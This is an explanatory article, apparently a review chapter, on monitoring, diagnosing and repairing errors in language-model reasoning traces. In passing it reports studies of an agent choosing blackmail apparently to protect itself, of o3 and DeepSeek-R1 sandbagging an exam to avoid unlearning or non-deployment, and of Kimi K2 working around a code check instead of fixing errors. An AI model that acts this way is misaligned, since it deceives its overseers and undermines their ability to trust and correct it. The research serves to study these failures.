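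If 80% of traces normally succeed and g_t is 0.5, M_t is 1 × 4 = 4. If g_t falls to 0.2, M_t rises to 16. The team sets the alarm threshold using a separate set of successful traces. They record the highest M_t in each trace and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed, with a margin for sampling error. Because they use each trace's maximum, the limit on false alarms applies to the whole trace, however long it is. With the team's settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful traces to set the threshold.

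In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the limit was 40%. The monitor's raw scores caught 84% of failing traces but also flagged 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% of failing traces and flagged 31% of successful ones. The guarantee depends on new traces resembling those used to set the threshold.

Limiting false alarms does not guarantee a benefit. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, those E-valuator rates would give 78 correct alarms and 279 false ones. The precision would be 22%, below the 25% needed for even the better action in the earlier table.

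### Why retries can fail

Hegde's first detector, based on a trace's wording and equations, flagged the answers to 540 of 1,319 school mathematics questions, and 473 of those answers were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. Llama-2-7B-chat then tried each flagged question again, with worked examples chosen to suit the apparent type of error.

The retries corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers (12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones (74.6%). The net gain of eight answers is too small to distinguish from chance. At these rates, retries break even when 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong, and even this precise detector was barely above that threshold.

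A perfect detector would not have helped much more. If all 540 retries had gone to wrong answers, and the newly flagged errors were as easy to repair as those in the test, the retries would have recovered 540 × 0.123 ≈ 66 of the 1,319 questions. Doubling the repair rate with the original detector would have gained about the same number.

The repair rate was low partly because few wrong traces had a correct beginning to preserve. At most about 16% contained a false equation after a correct first step. The rest either started with a false equation or, like the duck-egg trace, contained none, so correcting them meant solving the problem again. The high damage rate is also unsurprising, because the model gets most of these questions wrong and may well fail on a second attempt at one it happened to get right.

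Hegde expects some of these conclusions to apply to stronger models. The break-even arithmetic and the argument that checking a trace's equations cannot reveal a wrong plan carried out correctly do not depend on the model. However, the repair rate, the damage rate and the share of wrong traces with no false equation may be different, so repair might not be the main obstacle for a stronger model. If most of its errors were isolated slips late in otherwise sound working, better detection could be worth much more.

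### More informative corrections

Giving a model the missing fact can raise the repair rate considerably. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a checker compared models' claims with reference data and supplied the correct value when it found an error. The models then repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, and the errors the checker missed became the main limit on improvement. When a different check signalled only that an answer was unreliable, 46% of the regenerated answers were right. The first checker already had the correct values, which is rarely possible for an open-ended problem.

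A second model can also offer guidance without a reference answer. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), a "teacher" model intervened while a "student" model was reasoning. The interventions turned 25.5% of wrong answers right and 5.4% of right answers wrong. At those rates, the break-even precision is about 17%, meaning that intervening raises accuracy only if more than about 17% of the flagged answers would otherwise be wrong. Telling the teacher whether the student was right reduced the share of right answers turned wrong to 1.2%, but a live monitor normally lacks this information.

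Choosing which traces to interrupt also helps. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes a method that prompts a model to ask itself questions partway through its reasoning. When the method intervened every time, 23.3% of the affected answers would have been wrong without it. When a probe and a step-scoring model chose the cases, the share rose to 51.4% and the intervention helped more. The prompt's wording may also matter, since asking a model to check its work can imply that something is wrong. *UPAIR* (2026) therefore uses a neutral request to review the current approach, and only for traces that seem to have stalled.

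### When accurate predictions do not prevent failures

In *The Intervention Paradox* (February 2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues published an equivalent break-even rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. They trained a small language model to predict failures and tested two responses to its alarms. One undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, and the other kept the action and added a warning.

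The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples, but acting on its alarms did not raise any agent's success rate on HotpotQA. The table shows the best result from the four combinations of action and alarm setting, and the estimated result of undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise have failed.

| Agent's model | No intervention | Best real intervention | Perfect failure prediction |
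|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% |

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agents' poor response to correction is the main problem. The modest gains from perfect prediction support this, but the real predictor may also have performed worse in use than its AUROC suggests. Its test examples came from only 21 tasks. In one comparison using Qwen-3-8B, the agent succeeded on 51% of tasks when the predictor timed the interventions and 49% when they were timed randomly at the same frequency. Nearly all the damage on HotpotQA came from alarms at the first two steps, on tasks the agent would otherwise have solved immediately.

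The team recommends testing 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention before putting it into use. In this version of the rule, r is the share of all failures that the intervention recovers and d is the share of all successes that it disrupts, whether or not an alarm went off. Both rates therefore already include the effects of the detector's misses and false alarms. The intervention helps if the agent's failure rate without it is above d/(r + d).

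A trial on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, gave r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%. These values put the threshold at about 82%, below the agent's failure rate of 89%, so the rule predicted a benefit. On the full set of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%, as predicted. The estimate of d was uncertain, however, because the agent had succeeded on only about five of the 50 trial tasks in each run.

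### GUARD: brief branches at uncertain steps

Some live interventions have produced larger gains. Zhu and colleagues developed GUARD, which responds when the first token of a new reasoning segment has unusually high entropy. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It generates three possible continuations of up to 200 tokens each. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:".
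2. It calculates the average token entropy of each continuation.
3. It keeps the continuation with the lowest average and discards the others.
4. The model carries on from there until the next alarm.

To limit late reasoning, GUARD stops branching once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token allowance. If the model then generates "Wait", GUARD replaces the word with a marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer.

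The team tested GUARD on eight benchmarks covering competition mathematics, quantitative problems, coding and science. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Accuracy without GUARD | Accuracy with GUARD | Average output in tokens, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% | 45.0% | 6,600 → 7,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 59.8% | 6,000 → 6,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% | 71.3% | 6,600 → 7,500 |

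These are substantial gains for about 11% to 14% more output. Sampling several complete solutions and choosing among them used about 22,000 to 24,000 tokens on average and was less accurate for all three models. GUARD may generate somewhat more tokens than the table shows, since each alarm can produce up to 400 tokens that the method then discards. Gains varied between benchmarks. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 76.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (from 16 to 23 of 30 problems) but fell from 56.1% to 54.5% on graduate-level science questions.

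Much of the benefit may come from making the model answer before it reaches the token limit. Removing the late cut-off from the 7B version lowered average accuracy from 59.8% to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the unassisted model. Unassisted traces averaged 8,400 tokens on AIME 2024, so many probably reached the 10,000-token limit without giving an answer. Forcing an answer could produce correct results for some of these traces without correcting any mistake, and the gain might shrink with a higher limit.

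Removing any one of the branches lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points, so each contributes. But in the sign-error example, GUARD would discard a low-confidence branch that was working towards 68 and keep a high-confidence one that wrote 32. It is unclear how often this happens, because the published results give the net change in accuracy, not separate repair and damage rates.

### Stopping too early

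Software can also stop a trace to save computation when the answer seems ready. This carries a similar risk, because the model may have been about to correct itself. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues examined two common stopping signals in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (May 2026). Both use trial answers, obtained by interrupting the reasoning and asking the model to answer. One signal is high confidence in a trial answer, and the other is agreement between successive trial answers.

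The team argues that both signals show only that an answer seems ready, not that the reasoning is finished. For example, a trial answer of "21" could stay the same through steps 4 and 5 of the sign-error trace even if the model was about to recheck step 3.

The team's alternative, PUMA, first looks for reasoning that has become repetitive. A small model compares each step with the previous one, and PUMA requests a trial answer only when the two are similar enough. It normally stops the reasoning if the answer is the same at two such points and the reasoning model's confidence is high. A fallback rule can also end long, repetitive traces. The table shows each method's average results over five benchmarks on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

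| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 81.7% | 0% |
| Stop when trial answers agree (Answer Convergence) | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Stop when confidence is high (DEER) | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA | 82.5% | 28.2% |

Stopping on agreement lowered accuracy by 58.5 points, so it must have cut off many traces that would have ended correctly. The confidence-based method lost little accuracy here, but its repeated trial answers can require a lot of computation. On science questions with another model, it used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

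Premature stopping was much less of a problem in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026). The system cut short 369 of 768 traces and reduced the average response time by 34%. It gave 25 wrong answers after stopping early, and continuing would have corrected only two of them. The tasks and stopping rules differed from those in the PUMA study, so the harm measured in one system may be a poor predictor of the harm in another.

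Continuing to reason can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. On the puzzles Li and colleagues studied, between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a complete, correct solution at some point. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks and found that none was consistently best. When they stopped selected models at random points, answers switched between right and wrong more often than randomness in the model's output would explain. Some models kept reasoning in the answer itself after the software forced the reasoning to end.

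### States that precede a failure

An alarm would be easier to act on if it indicated the kind of mistake likely to come next. ARBOR, the puzzle-tracking method that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, provides some evidence that this is possible. It records the results the model has established, the assumptions still open and the approaches the model has ruled out. The team trained classifiers to distinguish the moments just before a failure from similar moments when the same failure could have happened but didn't.

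The table gives AUROCs for a game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. One classifier used the full record of the reasoning, and the other used only the position in the trace and the types of the preceding steps, such as "derive" or "check".

| Next failure | Full record | Step types and position |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons an approach that could still work | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Keeps searching after finding a correct solution | 0.87 | 0.87 |
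| Derives a result that earlier results rule out | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Builds on an assumption it has already rejected | 0.59 | 0.51 |

An operator could respond to each failure differently, by discouraging the model from switching approaches in the first case, stopping it in the second and prompting a check in the third. Li and colleagues propose interventions of this kind but have not tested them. The signals were weaker on the other two types of puzzle. Because the comparison used matched examples, the scores do not measure the precision an alarm would have in normal use. Running ARBOR live would require a call to a language model for every step, although the team suggests using its labels to train a monitor that needs less computation.

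The full record could prevent some harmful interventions. One existing remedy makes the model less likely to write words such as "alternatively", which often mark a change of approach. But about half of the changes these words marked were justified, because the earlier approach could no longer work. The models' own checks also caught fewer than a third of the steps that contradicted earlier results, so even a well-timed prompt to check the reasoning might repair few of these errors.

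## Reconstructing an error once the answer is known

Retrying a problem or asking the model to check its work often fails because neither addresses the particular mistake in the trace. Once the trace has ended and the right answer is known, an investigator can look for that mistake, usually without access to the model's hidden states.

### What the right answer adds

Knowing the right answer makes it much easier to tell that a trace is faulty, but it does little to help a reader judge the reasoning itself. Yeadon and colleagues showed this in September 2026 by giving their 237 physics solutions to eight language models acting as monitors. Each monitor had to decide whether a solution contained a false step and, if so, name the first one. The team varied what the monitors could read:

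- **Step by step:** the problem and the solution up to the current step, with one verdict per step. This is the closest to live monitoring.
- **Blind:** the problem and the complete solution.
- **Certified answer:** the same, plus the reference answer, which the prompt described as known to be correct. The prompt also warned that a right answer can hide a false step.

| Average over the monitors | Step by step | Blind | Certified answer |
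|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Faulty solutions in which the monitor named the exact step | 19.6% | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Faulty solutions missed | 42.2% | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. When the reference answer was labeled unverified in the prompt, balanced accuracy was 0.712.

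The improvement in catching faulty solutions came from those with wrong answers, where giving monitors the certified answer raised the share flagged by 29.9 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). This result provides no evidence that the certified answer helped monitors catch such solutions, although 24 are too few to rule out a small benefit.

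A program could score well without reading the argument. If it flagged every solution whose answer differs from the reference, it would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and wrongly flag none of the 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888, well above the monitors' average with the same information.

With the certified answer, monitors named the right step more often, but they also named a step after the error more often, in 34.7% of faulty solutions, up from 20.9%. This would happen if monitors worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, though the experiment doesn't establish that they did. In the sign-error trace, a monitor working backwards might stop at step 4, whose result of 16 cannot lead to 39, and never reach the error in step 3.

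The team then gave seven of the monitors 82 unchanged solutions with wrong answers, using a prompt that presented each solution's own answer as correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had correctly named the faulty step with no answer provided. The monitors passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false one. Claude Fable 5, the strongest monitor, flagged 83.3% of the faulty solutions with no answer and 19.2% when the prompt presented the wrong answer as correct.

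False answers could also make sound reasoning look faulty. When the team gave the monitor a wrong answer certified as correct for each of 50 sound solutions, the flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the monitor flagged a step in the working rather than the final answer. An investigator with a faulty answer key could therefore get a convincing account of a mistake the model never made. This risk is realistic because 16 of the 99 questions the team examined closely had reference answers that were wrong or physically defective.

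The step-by-step results suggest that checking a solution as it is written is harder than checking it afterwards, but seeing the rest of the solution helped much less than having the answer. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.023 when monitors could read the complete solution and by another 0.159 when they also had the certified answer. The 0.023 gain does not isolate the effect of seeing later steps, because the step-by-step monitors also made many more decisions per solution, and each one could raise a false alarm. This affected the weaker monitors most, with the share of sound solutions passed ranging from 17.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 96.7% for Fable 5.

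### Replacing a step and running the model again

An investigator can test whether a step mattered by removing it and letting the model continue without it. This is called counterfactual resampling. The searches for an unrecoverable step measure how much chance of success remains at each point, whereas resampling measures how much a particular step changed the outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply it to each sentence of a trace as follows:

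1. They keep the trace up to and including the sentence, sample 100 rollouts and record the answers.
2. They cut the trace just before the sentence and sample another 100 rollouts. The model now writes a new sentence in that place.
3. They discard the rollouts in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. They compare the two sets of answers.

The third step matters because a model often writes the same thing again, and the rollout then doesn't show what happens without the sentence.

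Step 3 of the sign-error trace is "50 − (−18) = 32", and there are 20 rollouts from each starting point. Suppose the two failures from the end of step 2 occurred because the model repeated the sign error.

| Rollouts | Answer 39 | Answer 21 |
|---|---|---|
| From the end of step 2, all | 18 | 2 |
| From the end of step 2, without those that repeat the error | 18 | 0 |
| From the end of step 3 | 4 | 16 |

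Bogdan and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(a) is the share of rollouts that give answer a without the original sentence, and q(a) is the share with it, then:

importance = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

With logarithms to base 2, the importance of step 3 is 1 × log(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. Keeping the two repeats would have given 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) = 1.65 bits, an underestimate. The number measures only how much the answers changed. To find out whether the step helped or hurt, the investigator has to look at the answers, which here went from all correct to mostly wrong.

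Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten mathematics problems. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered earlier work were more important on average than calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of rollouts with the right answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, then jumped at sentence 13, which introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which led to the correct answer of 19.

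An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, did not identify sentence 13 as important, presumably because the model had chosen a better approach by then but not yet carried it out. The method gives more weight to the sentence that completes a calculation, even if an earlier decision made that calculation almost inevitable. The earlier decision is usually more useful for explaining an error.

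The method takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of an average trace takes about 14,400 rollouts. The method also needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails to solve. Bogdan and colleagues chose ones it solved 25% to 75% of the time. If every rollout fails wherever it starts, as when the model lacks the ability to solve the problem, resampling for the right answer finds no step that made a difference.

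### When a removed step comes back

A removed idea can also reappear later in the trace. If the model drops the sign error at step 3 but makes the same mistake when it rechecks its work, the final answer will still be 21, and step 3 will seem unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample again each time similar content reappears. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds needed to keep its content out. They then compare the original answers only with those from traces in which the content never returned.

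They tried this on a test where a model acting as an agent can blackmail an employee, apparently to protect itself. The traces included sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds, fewer than any other type, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect. The experiment tests only the written sentences, so a model could still act on something it no longer wrote down.

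Resampling can also change the outcome more than editing a trace by hand. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into traces from the blackmail test and a similar test of whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces mostly had little effect on the outcome. When they sampled sentences from the model at the same point in the trace and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some insertions the behaviour disappeared. Models often ignored or quickly overwrote text that did not fit what came before. Experiments that plant errors, such as Jia and Mu's, may therefore underestimate the damage that a model's own errors do, though findings about decisions of this kind may not apply to arithmetic.

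Deliberately corrupting steps can give misleading results for another reason. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examined tests that corrupt part of a finished solution and ask a model to answer after reading it. School mathematics solutions often end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When the solutions had no answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model was mostly copying the stated answer, so the test measured the position of that answer rather than which steps the model needed.

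The effect fades in larger models. When correct working ended with a wrong answer line, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The effect may partly explain why a wrong number planted in the last step of a school mathematics solution does much more damage than one planted early. Resampling avoids the problem because the model writes everything after the changed step, including any answer line.

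### Errors without a decisive step

Sometimes no single step causes the error. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint had an effect and, for each, one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 answers, and repeated this with one more sentence of the trace each time.

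The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually along the trace. No sentence was so clearly wrong that the model immediately retracted it. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Traces written with a hint contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

An investigator looking for one bad step could easily miss a gradual influence like this. With 100 rollouts from each position and a true rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two positions is about 7 percentage points. A sentence that shifts the rate by 2 percentage points would be indistinguishable from noise, even if 20 such sentences together decided the outcome.

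Pooling many traces can reveal smaller effects. To study how Qwen3-8B judged job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the effect over each group. For example, sentences describing the applicant as overqualified consistently made rejection more likely. This method identifies the kinds of statement that tend to change a model's decision, but not what decided a particular case.

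### Which remedy would have worked

An investigator can also learn about a failure by trying several remedies on the problem and seeing which ones work. Islah, Abbes and colleagues did this in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (June 2026) for 1,423 problems that small reasoning models had failed at least once. Trying again was enough for 43% of the problems. For another 37.1%, retries failed at least half the time and another remedy had a success rate at least 5 percentage points higher. None of the remedies worked on the remaining 20%.

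The remedies differ in what they can change. Before it picks a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Retrying leaves the logits unchanged and relies on a luckier draw. Raising the temperature divides them all by the same number, which makes unlikely tokens more likely but leaves their order unchanged. The other remedies mix in the logits of an earlier version of the model, from before its training in reasoning:

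mixed logit = 0.7 × (current model's logit) + 0.3 × (earlier version's logit)

Suppose the current model gives a wrong token a logit of 2 and the right one a logit of 1, while the earlier version gives them 0 and 3. The mixed logits are 1.4 and 1.6, so the right token now ranks first. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would instead give 1.33 and 0.67, and the wrong token would still rank first. If a problem is solved only with mixing, the model probably ranks a wrong step first at some point, rather than just being unlucky in sampling. However, Islah and colleagues found that successful repairs did not always come from such a simple reversal in ranking.

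The team also tested whether they could predict the right remedy from the failed attempts. They sorted problems into four groups using only the token probabilities. Retries rescued 39.6% of the problems in one group and 65.1% in another, so the failed attempts did contain information about whether trying again was worthwhile. But the team could not predict the best remedy for an individual problem better than a simple baseline. Choosing a remedy for each group, with a further split by how easily the probabilities could be shifted, rescued 891 problems, compared with 879 for the best single remedy and 860 for retrying everything. The team gave each group the remedy that had scored best in it, so part of this small gain could be chance.

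### From a diagnosis to a repair prompt

A diagnosis is more useful when many failures share the same cause. Sourav and Balwani found such a pattern in logic formulas that have no solution. Consider this one:

(A or B) and (A or not-B) and (not-A or B) and (not-A or not-B)

Setting both A and B to true satisfies the first three clauses but not the fourth. A model that tries assignments may overlook the failed clause and report a solution. To prove that none exists, it has to check both values of A. If A is true, the third clause requires B to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. If A is false, the first two clauses conflict in the same way.

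Llama3-70B got 52.6% of the solvable formulas right, but only 15.9% of the unsolvable ones at the same difficulty levels. In 80% of its completed answers to unsolvable formulas, it claimed that a solution existed. In the traces behind these claims, the model tested assignments when it needed to prove that none worked, so Sourav and Balwani concluded that it was using the wrong procedure.

They then had the model attempt the same formulas again with two prompts. In the generic retry, they told the model that its previous answer might be incorrect and asked it to try again carefully. In the proof-search prompt, they told it that the formula might have no solution. They instructed it to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences of each, look for a clause that could not be satisfied, and claim a solution only after checking every clause.

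| Attempt | Accuracy | False claims of a solution corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% | |
| Generic retry | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Proof-search prompt | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

All three accuracy figures are consistent with a set of 60 formulas, of which the model originally got 8 right. If the set was that size, the generic retry corrected 6 wrong answers but made all 8 right answers wrong, while the proof-search prompt made only one right answer wrong. The share of reasoning sentences in which the model looked for contradictions also rose from 6.6% to 11.0%.

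The improvement is large, but it does not show that the diagnosis was entirely right. None of the formulas had a solution, so a model that answered "no solution" every time would have scored 100%, and the prompt had suggested that answer. The researchers checked only the final label, not whether the proof was valid. The prompt was also longer and more detailed than the generic retry. A fairer comparison would include solvable formulas, to show how often the prompt turns a right answer into a wrong one. It would also include an equally long prompt that suggests the formula may be unsolvable but does not explain how to prove it.

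Sourav and Balwani used a solver to select the false claims before applying the remedy. The operator of a live system would need some other way to decide when to use the prompt, because the pattern gives almost no early warning.

### The dispute over o3's deliberate mistakes

A change that stops a behaviour may not show what caused it, because another explanation may predict the same result. Researchers have disagreed over such a case involving o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In the test, a model takes an arithmetic exam and finds a document stating that if it scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. Both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

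One explanation is that the models misunderstood what the user wanted. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that R1 often took the document as an instruction to do badly. The researchers who favoured this explanation designed two changes to make the user's wishes clearer without telling the model to do its best:

- The first removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the consequences as a note for developers, and made the document longer.
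- The second moved the consequences into a log of past changes. An entry there said that the policy still applied but that the developers had removed it from the document so that models would not see it.

Either change largely stopped the sandbagging in R1. The researchers then tried both changes on o3 without adapting them and got a similar result. They initially concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the behaviour in both models.

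A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed. That study had varied the consequence of a high score. The model underperformed when the consequence threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when it was unrelated to either. General confusion about the document should have lowered its scores in both cases.

The first group replied that the prompt mentioned deployment, so a threat not to deploy the model conflicted with the user's apparent wishes in a way that other consequences did not. That conflict could have caused the confusion. The critic responded with results from prompts that did not mention deployment, with 200 runs per condition. Many of these prompts still produced statistically significant sandbagging when the threat concerned deployment or unlearning, and the unrelated consequences still produced none. The first group accepted that this answered their objection.

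The two sides ended up closer than their opening statements suggested. The first group withdrew their strong conclusion about o3 but still held that the two successful changes were evidence of confusion in their version of the test, whose document differed from the original. The critic claimed only that confusion could not explain all of o3's behaviour. He also argued that investigators can almost always find some combination of changes that makes a behaviour disappear, so finding one proves little. The first group answered that they had designed their changes to test a specific hypothesis and had not searched through dozens of alternatives.

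Both sets of results could be correct. Suppose o3 underperforms only if a high score threatens its deployment *and* the wording lets it conclude that the user would accept a low score. Removing either condition would stop the behaviour. Each group would then have found a real cause but would be wrong to call it the whole explanation.

A failed intervention can mislead in the same way. When the first group added only a sentence saying that the exam was meant to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, compared with 6.3% after the group's more thorough changes. In its reasoning, R1 mentioned the new sentence but gave more weight to the document. Someone who had tried only that sentence might have ruled out confusion as the explanation too early.

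*Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such cases, argues in its abstract that behaviour alone cannot establish bad intent, because confusion can produce the same action. The same problem arises with ordinary mistakes. If the model corrects the sign error after being told to "check your signs", the advice about signs may have helped, or the model may have needed only a second look. Trying an equally long prompt that asks for a second look without mentioning signs would help show which.

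Experiments like these require investigators to recreate the original situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and a copy of the file system as the minimum developers should save. Even that may not be enough if the model used an outside service that has since changed.

### Asking the model what went wrong

A user can also ask the model, "Why did you get that wrong?" The model replies by processing the conversation so far, which contains the problem, the answer, the user's complaint and, if the service keeps it, the chain of thought. Its hidden states for the earlier text are also available, so the reply could draw on information that the model never wrote down. But nothing ensures that it does, and the model can produce a plausible explanation by rereading its chain of thought as an outsider would and using general knowledge of common mistakes.

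A user's complaint may shape the model's explanation. Yeadon and colleagues did not test follow-up questions, but their monitors often invented faults in sound solutions when told in the prompt that a conflicting answer was correct. A model might do the same if a user wrongly insists that it made a mistake. The study also found no clear sign that Gemini 3.1 Pro had special insight into its own written work. The model wrote a third of the solutions and also served as a monitor, but it was not significantly better or worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of other models.

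Models can also be wrong about how they reached a right answer. In 2025, Anthropic traced Claude's computation and found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1.

Tests support some of the reasons models state for their errors. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, had to add an automatic check to a software library that already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, it worked around the check instead of fixing the errors, and it often remarked in its chain of thought that fixing them would be a lot of work. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became less common, as expected if the model was avoiding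 work. The model also sometimes wrote that its approach was more proper than the user's, but when the investigators asked about the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors in place.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply this kind of test on a large scale. They judge an explanation by whether it predicts how the model will behave when someone edits the prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

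randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names apparently led the model to treat 10 as an upper limit instead of following the arithmetic.

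A system called CHIVE finds and investigates such cases automatically. It samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. In another case, a model invented a file name because the prompt required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured results to score predictions.

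They also trained two Qwen models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour. Each model received its earlier response and a question such as "If the parameters max/min were renamed to a/b, would your description change?" An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. Training substantially improved the models' predictions. They also got better at a task that was not in the training data, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer.

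The models may have succeeded by learning which kinds of edit usually matter, without observing their own computation, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that the models introspect. A yes-or-no prediction also requires someone to suggest a cause first. Answering a user's question requires an explanation in the model's own words, and training the models to give one produced weaker and mixed results. Earlier results from planted hints may also be too optimistic. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points on hinted questions but only 2 in a more general test.

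A user can still test the model's explanation. Suppose the explanation is that the model got 21 because it lost the minus sign when copying −18 from the line above. If so, the model should usually answer 68 when asked for 50 − (−18) in a new conversation, because the question itself includes the sign. If it keeps answering 32, a copying slip is not the main cause. If it answers 68, the explanation remains possible, but the shorter question may just have been easier.

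## Tracing an error through the model's internals

The sign error could have come from a lost minus sign or a misapplied rule, and asking the model does little to show which. Someone with access to the model's weights can look for the cause in its computation. But a hidden state is thousands of unlabelled numbers, so they first have to re-express the computation in parts that people can interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models at the time.

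### From hidden states to a graph

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. An MLP consists of many simple units called neurons, and a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a substitute that takes the MLP's input and approximates its output. The transcoder's units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's neurons, but only a few are active at once. Researchers can often label a feature, for example "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5", by looking at the texts that activate it. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features.

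An investigation then goes through five steps:

1. The researchers swap the MLPs for the transcoder. Anthropic's companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the result a replacement model.
2. They run the prompt that produced the error. Wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's, they add the difference back as an "error node", which has no readable meaning. They copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, from the original model.
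3. They work backwards from the answer to calculate how much each active feature contributed to it, directly or through other features. This gives an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features and whose edges show how strongly one node affects another.
4. They remove the weak nodes and edges, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They form a hypothesis from the graph and test it in the original model. They suppress or boost a group of features and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

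If the graph for the token "32" in the sign-error trace contained features for subtracting 18 but none for subtracting a negative number, this would suggest that the model had lost the minus sign. If boosting the missing features then changed the answer to 68, that would support the hypothesis.

### Why Claude invented an author's paper

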